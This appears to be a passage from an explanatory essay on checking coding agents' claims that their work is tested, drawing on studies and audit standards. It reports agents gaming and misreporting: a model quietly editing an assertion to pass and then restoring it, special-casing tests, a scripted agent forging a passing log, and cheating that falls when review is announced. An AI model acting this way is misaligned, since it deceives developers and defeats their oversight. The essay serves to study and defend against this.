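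A verifier told to refute a claim can also see failure in good work. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an agent successfully sorted files into folders. A judge was told in its prompt that an expert had independently found a failure. It confirmed that all 21 files had moved, as it had without that statement in the prompt, but then called one requirement unmet on a reading it described as "debatable" and scored the run at 45%. Telling a verifier to assume a claim is false is not quite the same as telling it that an expert found the claim false, but the two are close enough that a developer should ask for the failing case as well as the verdict.

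### Is checking easier than building?

Some claims are plainly easier to check than to make true. A verifier can refute the claim that all discounts work by finding one order with a wrong price, while the builder has to get every price right. Checking the claim "120 tests run, all pass" takes a single command in a clean environment.

Showing that no wrong price exists is harder, because the verifier would have to consider every combination of code, basket and customer, much as the builder did. In Song's experiments, no reviewing condition found more than about 40% of the planted errors per review. *TensorBench* (2026) used model judges to decide, among other things, whether agents had added empty tests. The judges' overall verdicts agreed only weakly (0.37 after allowing for chance).

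An adversary's failure to break a claim is weaker evidence than its success. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes using one model to attack another's proofs in economics, points out that a verifier that fails to break a claim has not certified it. A mistake that both models share would survive any number of attacks.

### Invented faults

The most common practical complaint about adversarial reviewers is that they report bugs that don't exist. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, closed their bug bounty after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of reports confirmed as bugs below 5%. It also reports that HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, paused one in March 2026 for a similar reason.

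Adding more reviewers does not always solve this. In the same paper, more than 80 agents, some of them explicitly told to refute the claim, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a security flaw that would let an attacker learn secrets from the way it reacts to malformed messages. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

A reviewer's knowledge can also be out of date. Song counted 1,995 findings by models from other companies that matched no planted error. In 136 of them, the reviewer had apparently declared some feature or tool non-existent, possibly because it was missing from that reviewer's training data. (Some of the other unmatched findings may be real errors that nobody had planted.)

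False alarms do harm if the builder acts on them. In one of Qiu and Gill's cases, an agent had to add one option to an astronomy library. The reviewer raised a concern about what would happen if a user called a certain function separately, and the critic did not reject it. The agent wrote extra code to handle that case, and the result failed hidden tests that a simpler patch had passed.

Proponents of adversarial verification can reply that fault reports should be checked adversarially too. In *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026), several models looked for security holes, and a verifier from another model family checked their reports against the code. The verifier reduced the number of harmless samples flagged from 119 to 78 out of 130, without losing any correct detections. However, a tool that flags 60% of harmless code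 still wastes a lot of time.

A better remedy is to accept a reported fault only with a case that anyone can run. The shop's developer could spend an afternoon investigating "Expired codes look wrong", but would need only seconds to confirm "An order of 2,000 pence with the code TEN returns 1,900 instead of the requested 10% off". *CP-Agent* (2026), a system for programming contests, treats a failing generated test as a reason to investigate further. In 19 cases where generated tests had wrongly failed a correct program, the false alarm never caused an otherwise successful run to fail.

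### Cost and delay

Qiu and Gill's arrangement used about 4.5 times as many tokens on SWE-bench Verified as a plain run and solved 18 more of the 500 tasks. Each additional solved task therefore took as many extra tokens as plain runs on nearly a hundred tasks. They suggest starting the reviewer and the critic only when the main agent is uncertain or the change affects risky code. The first condition relies on the main agent to report its own uncertainty, which makes it a poor trigger if the developer wants to check that agent's account. The developer can set the second condition in advance because it depends on the code.

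The builder or the developer may also have to wait through several rounds of argument between models, which account for most of the expense. Re-running 120 small tests takes seconds, and the developer can do it before deciding whether a longer investigation is worthwhile.

### Who checks the verifier?

Suppose the verifier reports that it tried 40 orders and found no wrong price. This is another work report, and the verifier may have tried only four orders, or none. A third agent could check the verifier's report, but the third agent's report would need checking too.

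If the verifier claims to have found a fault, the chain can stop there. *Maestro* (2026), a system that writes mathematical proofs about programs, lets its agents claim that a statement is false, but reports the claim as unverified unless it comes with a proof or counterexample that compiles in Lean. Lean is a language in which a small program checks every step, so the developer needs to trust that program but not the agent. In the shop example, a failing order also lets the developer confirm the fault without trusting the agent, provided that the developer runs it and agrees about the correct price.

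When a verifier reports no faults, the developer has nothing to run to confirm the report, so they have to find out how good the verifier is. In *Veritas* (2026), an agent read the scoring programs of several benchmarks and reported suspected defects. As a control, the researchers also gave it one scoring program that they had written to be correct and another in which they had planted a defect. A second agent tried to refute each report, and the researchers confirmed a defect only after running a solution that the scoring program judged wrongly. One program for a genetics task, for example, did not penalize naming the wrong genes.

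The shop's developer can do the same by giving the verifier one version of the checkout in which TEN takes off only 5% and one known to charge correctly, without saying which is which. After enough trials, the developer can calculate the verifier's detection rate and false alarm rate. These rates will make the verifier look better than it is if the planted faults are easier to find than real ones, but they don't depend on its own assessment of its accuracy. An execution record can separately show whether the verifier tried 40 orders.

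Such checks are worth the effort even when the verifier is an ordinary program. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports finding 28 defects in its own benchmark's verifiers. Of these, 24 could deny credit for correct work, and two let incorrect work pass.

### When the verifier reads only the builder's record

An adversarial reviewer cannot detect a false report if the evidence it reads contains no sign of the problem. Suppose 100 reports are false and 10 of them leave no trace in the builder's record. Two reviewers who read that record will both miss those 10. If each also misses 10 of the remaining 90, independently of the other, each misses 20% in total, as before. Both will miss about one of those 90 by chance, so about 11 false reports will get past both reviewers.

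That is almost the same as the 12 for a correlation of 0.5, although these two reviewers share only the file they read. Using a reviewer from a different company or a harsher prompt wouldn't change the number, and adding a hundred more reviewers could not bring it below 10. A reviewer who ran the code might bring it below 10, because they would no longer depend on what the record contains.

Proponents can fairly reply that this objection applies to hostile second opinions and not to verification, since a verifier gathers its own evidence. But if an adversarial verifier has a clean environment and permission to run code, and it finds the wrong price, it may have succeeded because of the environment rather than the adversarial instruction. None of the experiments described here compares a neutral verifier with an adversarial one when both can run the same things. Without that comparison, the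 case for giving verifiers access to independent evidence is stronger than the case for telling them to be adversarial.

The verifier should also receive the developer's request, because the builder's summary may leave out the same requirement as its code. Some people prefer to withhold the requirements so that the reviewer judges the work on its merits. When Song withheld them from three reviewing models, the two weaker models' scores rose by 2 to 3 points and the strongest model's score did not change. Song did not test whether any of these differences was more than chance. A verifier could hardly check the shop's delivery charges without the rule about the United Kingdom.

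### Human and model verifiers

People may not be better than models at detecting false records. The volunteers who looked for altered records detected 37% of them, fewer than any of the three models. In OpenAI's audit of a coding benchmark, however, engineers identified tests with insufficient coverage about twice as often as the investigating agents did. The volunteers had to spot an inconsistency in a long log, while the engineers had to notice that something was missing, which requires an idea of what a sensible user would want.

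A person might also add value by making different mistakes from a model. This is plausible, but the studies of shared errors described here compared models with models or people with people. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the programs that so often failed together were all written by people.

Models are far cheaper than human reviewers, so a developer can run one on every change. The engineers in OpenAI's audit carried out 1,430 separate reviews, five for each suspicious task, and few companies could do that for routine work. The low cost also makes it easier to measure how well a model finds faults, because a developer can test it on a thousand planted faults overnight, far more than a colleague would agree to review. But the measurements have to be repeated when the vendor updates the model.

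People's clearest advantage over models is accountability. The rules for IV&V are written for an organisation that signs its findings, answers questions about them and can lose a contract or a reputation. A model has nothing to lose, so if its approval turns out to be worthless, the responsibility falls on whoever decided to rely on it. But people can also sign without examining the work. Many of the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews approved changes after skimming the agent's summary, which adds a name to the agent's claim but no independent check.

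The developer can use both. A model can search for orders that the checkout prices wrongly, and a person can run the few it finds. Whether some of those are faults will depend on what the shop intended. If the verifier reports that a customer who applies two discount codes pays nothing, and the request never mentioned combining codes, the developer has to decide whether that is a fault, because neither the tests nor another model can settle it.

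## Matching the evidence to the claim and choosing how much to check

A developer doesn't need mutation testing just to check whether 120 tests exist, but a signed log does little to show whether those tests would catch a wrong price. The table lists the minimum evidence needed to settle each of the five claims that "it's tested" can include. It measures how long each check takes in runs of the test suite, because a run may take five seconds in one project and five hours in another.

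| Claim | Least evidence that settles it | What remains open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests exist | The test runner's own list of the tests it finds in the delivered commit | Whether anyone has run them | Less than one run |
| They ran on this version | An execution record of the run, with no later change to the code, or a re-run | Whether they passed and, after a re-run, whether the builder had ever run them | Almost nothing if someone already keeps the record, otherwise one run |
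| They passed | A re-run of the delivered commit in a clean environment | Whether they check anything | One run, plus repeats for flaky tests |
| They execute the stated share of the code | A new coverage measurement, using the developer's choice of tool, settings and files | Whether any test would notice a wrong result | One slower run |
| They would fail if the code were wrong | Runs on deliberately faulty copies, and a comparison of the expected results with the request | Faults that nobody planted and requirements that nobody listed | Up to one run per faulty copy, plus a person's time |

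An execution record with an exit code of 0 comes close to showing that the tests passed, but the agent may have run a different version of the tests from the one it delivered. In three Truthgate runs, Ghosh found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 had changed an impossible assertion so that it would pass, run the tests, and then restored the original, leaving no trace in the finished files. A re-run uses the test files as delivered, so a temporary edit can't affect its result.

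Now suppose the builder wrote tests without assertions and reported "120 tests run, all pass, 90% branch coverage", and the developer works down the table. The test runner lists 120 tests, so they exist. A process log kept outside the builder's control shows that pytest ran after the last edit, so the tests ran on this version. All 120 pass again in a clean container. The coverage tool shows that they take 162 of 180 branches, or 90%. However, the builder's settings left out the file that handles refunds, and including it changes the figure to 168 of 200, or 84%. The developer can object to the omission but can't call the 90% false, because the builder didn't report which files the figure covered.

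Finally, the developer makes 40 faulty copies of the checkout. The tests fail on six of them, all because the fault crashes the program, so the mutation score is 15%. This result should stop the release, even though it doesn't contradict the report.

If the suite takes five seconds, these runs together take about four minutes. If it takes an hour, the faulty copies alone could take 40 hours, and the developer has to decide what to leave out.

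### Re-running a random sample

Suppose each of the 120 tests drives a real browser through a purchase and takes ten minutes. A full re-run then takes 20 hours, so the developer picks a few tests at random from the builder's list and re-runs only those. Suppose also that 12 of the claimed tests are missing or fail when re-run.

The first test picked is one of the 108 sound ones with probability 108/120. If it is, 107 of the remaining 119 are sound, so the chance that the next is sound too is 107/119, and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives the chance that a sample of k tests contains no bad one. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

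1 − C(108, k) ÷ C(120, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 10 tests the chance is about 67%, and with 30 it is about 97%. Here is the same calculation for smaller numbers of bad tests.

| Bad tests among the 120 | Sample of 10 (100 minutes) | Sample of 20 (200 minutes) | Sample of 30 (5 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 67% | 90% | 97% |
| 3 | 23% | 42% | 58% |
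| 1 | 8% | 17% | 25% |

A random sample of 30 of the 120 tests will almost certainly expose a builder that made up a tenth of its results, and a single failure is reason enough to run the other 90. But if only one test is bad, the sample will miss it three times out of four. That may not matter for a test of a button's colour, but if it is the only test that checks that customers aren't charged twice, the developer should run it whether or not it is in the sample.

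*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) works out how much a reviewer with limited time can establish. It gives a similar example with 100 requirements, in which the reviewer checks one at random in each round and carries out nine checks in ten correctly. At an error tolerance of 5%, even this reviewer needs more than 300 passed checks, far more than the 20 rounds available.

The percentages in the table also assume that the builder has no influence on the sample. A builder that chooses the ten tests can choose ten sound ones, and the chance of finding a bad one falls from 67% to zero. The same happens if it learns which tests the developer will pick and repairs only those. So the developer should first freeze the commit, then draw the sample with a random number generator that the builder can't access, and draw a new sample for each check. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026)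 describes a way for customers to check the work of companies that train and run models for them. It adds that unpredictable checks deter tampering, because any altered piece of the work might be checked.

The list the developer samples from also matters. If the 12 bad tests are missing and the developer samples from the test files, no sample can include them. Under *AS 2315*, a sampling standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies in the United States, an auditor looking for omitted items must sample from a source that includes them, such as shipping documents when some sales may be missing from the accounts. In the shop, the developer would sample from the builder's list of 120 to find tests the builder never wrote, and from the original request to find requirements it never implemented. Only a sample from the request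 could reveal the forgotten rule about free delivery in the United Kingdom.

Sampling is more attractive when a company receives thousands of reports. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a method for auditing companies that run language models for others, relies on the fact that the number of checks needed depends on the share of dishonest answers and the confidence wanted, not on the total. If 10% of reports are false and a check always exposes a false one, 29 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether there are 3,000 reports or 3 million. Even a weak check can work if repeated enough. In the paper's example, 10% of answers are dishonest, and a check that catches only 1% of those and never raises a false alarm needs about 3,000 repetitions for a 95% chance of catching one. Reading written records doesn't meet the no-false-alarm condition, because every reader in the experiment with altered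 records also flagged some clean ones.

Rare problems take far more checks to find. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether people still understand the research that AI does for them. If a quarter of audits would reveal a failure, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one. If only 1.8% would, the rate of severe overselling in the August 2026 study of coding sessions, it would take 254 audits to have the same chance. The proposal therefore relies more on warning signs when failures are rare, but keeps some random audits so that the results can show trends.

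### How auditors rank evidence

Financial auditors face a problem similar to the developer's, because a company writes its own accounts, keeps most of the records behind them and has an interest in how they look. According to PCAOB's *AS 1105*, evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, if the auditor obtained it directly, and if it is an original document rather than a copy. The standard also warns that more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality. For example, having ten reviewers read the builder's log wouldn't make up for flaws in the log.

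PCAOB's *AS 2301* ranks ways of testing a company's internal controls, such as a rule that a second person must approve each payment, by how much evidence they provide. From least to most, they are asking the staff, watching them, reading the documents, and independently carrying out the control again, which auditors call *reperformance*. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. For a coding agent, the equivalents would be asking it, watching its session, reading its logs and re-running its tests.

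The comparison holds well for the difference between tests that pass and tests that catch faults. PCAOB requires auditors to test whether a control operates as designed and, separately, whether the design would prevent or detect errors. A suite of 120 tests without assertions would pass the first check but fail the second. *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 500 Audit Evidence* (2025), the British Financial Reporting Council's version of the international standard, states that evidence that inventory exists can't replace evidence of what it is worth. It also states that an outside source may be unreliable if it lacks knowledge. For example, a CI service that runs the builder's empty tests is independent of the builder but has no information about the correct prices.

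But auditors also trust written evidence more than spoken evidence, which makes little sense for coding agents because they can write a false log as easily as a false sentence. The FRC's example is that a record written during a meeting is more reliable than someone's later account of it. Ghosh scripted an agent to write a passing test log without running any tests, and a simple keyword checker that read the report, the logs and the changed files accepted it. The same checker detected the fake log when it read the session transcript, which the agent had not written.

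Another difference is that auditors can add up errors in money. In a PCAOB example, an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of 3,000 dollars. The sample is a twentieth of the items, so the auditor projects an overstatement of 60,000 dollars for all 1,000 and compares it with the largest tolerable error. Software faults have no common unit like this. Twenty misaligned buttons do less harm than charging one customer twice, so a developer can estimate from a sample how many tests are bad but not how much harm they will do.

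In August 2026, the IAASB, which issues the international standard ISA 500, proposed revising it and two related standards. *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (IAASB, 2026) would strengthen the requirements for judging whether information is relevant and reliable. The consultation is open until 15 December 2026.

### Announcing a check

Both the American and the British standard warn auditors that people may work differently when someone is watching. This makes observation weaker evidence for an auditor, since staff may follow the rules only on the day they are watched. A developer might welcome the effect and try to produce it in every session.

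Ghosh measured it by adding one sentence to the instructions of Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each time, the model attempted the same 60 impossible tasks, which it could pass only by cheating. Ghosh also gave it 30 ordinary tasks to see whether honest work suffered.

| Sentence added | Cheats on 60 impossible tasks | Tasks where cheating stopped / started | Passes on 30 ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | | 29 |
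| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript "to check for cheating or test tampering" | 8 | 15 / 1 | 29 |
| "A person will review your work and the test results afterwards." | 6 | 16 / 0 | 28 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 | 16 / 0 | 29 |
| "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." | 1 | 21 / 0 | 28 |

Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. When Ghosh repeated the experiment with the sentence "This session is recorded.", the model cheated on 6 tasks with it and 24 without it. The number of honest passes barely changed, although 30 tasks are too few to rule out a small drop.

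The plain rule reduced cheating the most, which suggests that the model wasn't cheating less simply because it expected someone to catch it. If that were the reason, the plain rule should have worked least well, and the sentence about recording, which mentions no reader, should have worked less well than the promise of a reviewer. Perhaps all four sentences simply remind the model that special-casing a test is wrong. The plain rule also had an advantage because it names the one method the model used in every cheat.

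That doesn't rule out expected detection. A model that reads a rule may infer that somebody will enforce it, and a model that reads about a recording may infer that there is a rule, so every sentence could have worked in both ways. To separate them, an experiment would need something like a rule and a believable promise that nobody will look at the work.

Ghosh came close to this in another experiment. The prompt included the sentence about recording but also offered a private tool for running commands, which it falsely described as "not recorded or reviewed". If the model had only been avoiding the record, it might have moved its cheating to the private tool. It cheated on 4 of the 60 tasks, compared with 6 when it had no private tool, and wrote none of the 4 cheats through the tool. The experiment was large enough to detect a return to the original level of cheating, but it would probably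 have missed an increase half that size. An agent that expected a review also had little to gain from the private tool, because a special case still ends up in the delivered code, where a reviewer could find it whichever tool the model used to write it.

Adding one of these sentences takes almost no effort, so a developer may as well do it. It should go in the prompt before work begins, because in 16 of 55 cheats the agent wrote the special case into its first version of the code, before it ran any tests. The benefit may not last. Ghosh tested these sentences almost entirely on one model, with one wording for each, and warns that other models may discount them. A notice also doesn't show which of the remaining passes are cheats.

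If the developer announces checks only for some sessions, the builder will probably misreport less often in those sessions than in the others. To estimate how often it misreports overall, the developer should give it the same notice in every session and decide afterwards which sessions to check.

### Checking everything or checking by stakes

A developer could check every claim in every report, or save the effort for the claims where an error would do the most harm.

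Checking everything makes the most sense when a machine does the checking. The PCAOB allows auditors to sample, but lists automated procedures as one situation where they might examine every item. Re-running 120 small tests takes seconds, so a developer who re-runs only 30 saves almost no time and may miss a failure. Checks on hand-picked tests also provide no evidence about the rest, so even if the ten most important tests are sound, the other 110 may still be invented.

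The developer can also misjudge the stakes, especially when relying on the builder's description of its own work. A change labelled "tidy up formatting" may alter how the shop rounds prices. And a small false claim can matter more when the next agent relies on it.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) draws on economists' models of inspection, in which one party decides whether to break a rule and another decides whether to pay for an inspection. In these models, a harsher penalty makes the inspector check less often, while the frequency of violations depends only on the inspector's costs and benefits. Suppose a check costs the developer 10 pounds and missing a false report costs 200. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 5% of reports are false, so if the builder adapts to how often the developer checks, false reports will settle at about 5%. If an automated check costs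 1 pound, they will settle at 0.5%. A builder can't adapt like this within one session, but training could have the same effect over many sessions.

The argument for checking changes according to their stakes is that human attention is limited. Suppose the shop's builder delivers 100 changes a month. A fault in any of 5 of these changes would cost 10,000 pounds, and a fault in any of the other 95 would cost 50 pounds. One change in ten is faulty, and a careful person who spends two hours checking a change catches 80% of faults.

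| Changes that a person checks | Hours | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| The 5 costly ones | 10 | £4,000 |
| All 100 | 200 | £4,380 |

The last 190 hours save 380 pounds, or 2 pounds an hour. The figure could be even lower, because someone who has to read 100 changes will probably start to skim, and would then check the five costly changes less carefully too. Auditors reason in much the same way. The PCAOB tells them to obtain more persuasive evidence where the risk is higher and, in its standard on sampling, to examine an item individually if they can't justify leaving it to a sample.

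These arguments apply to different kinds of work, so the developer can use a different policy for each. The CI service can re-run the whole suite and measure coverage on every commit. The developer can reserve mutation testing of a slow suite, hidden tests and human review for changes that affect what customers pay. The developer should identify those changes by the files they touch rather than by the builder's summary, because the builder can't hide which files it changed.

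The developer should still fully check a random sample of the remaining changes. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* includes a hidden random review of work that the auditor did not flag, so that missed errors can still be detected. The PCAOB similarly wants auditors to include some low-value items and make some unannounced checks. Examining 5 of the 95 low-stakes changes each month takes another 10 hours. If one of the 95 is a high-stakes change with the wrong label, the sample has only a 5% chance of including it. If there is one such change every month, the chance of examining at least one over a year is about 48%. After finding one, the developer can add the file it touched to the list that always gets a careful check.
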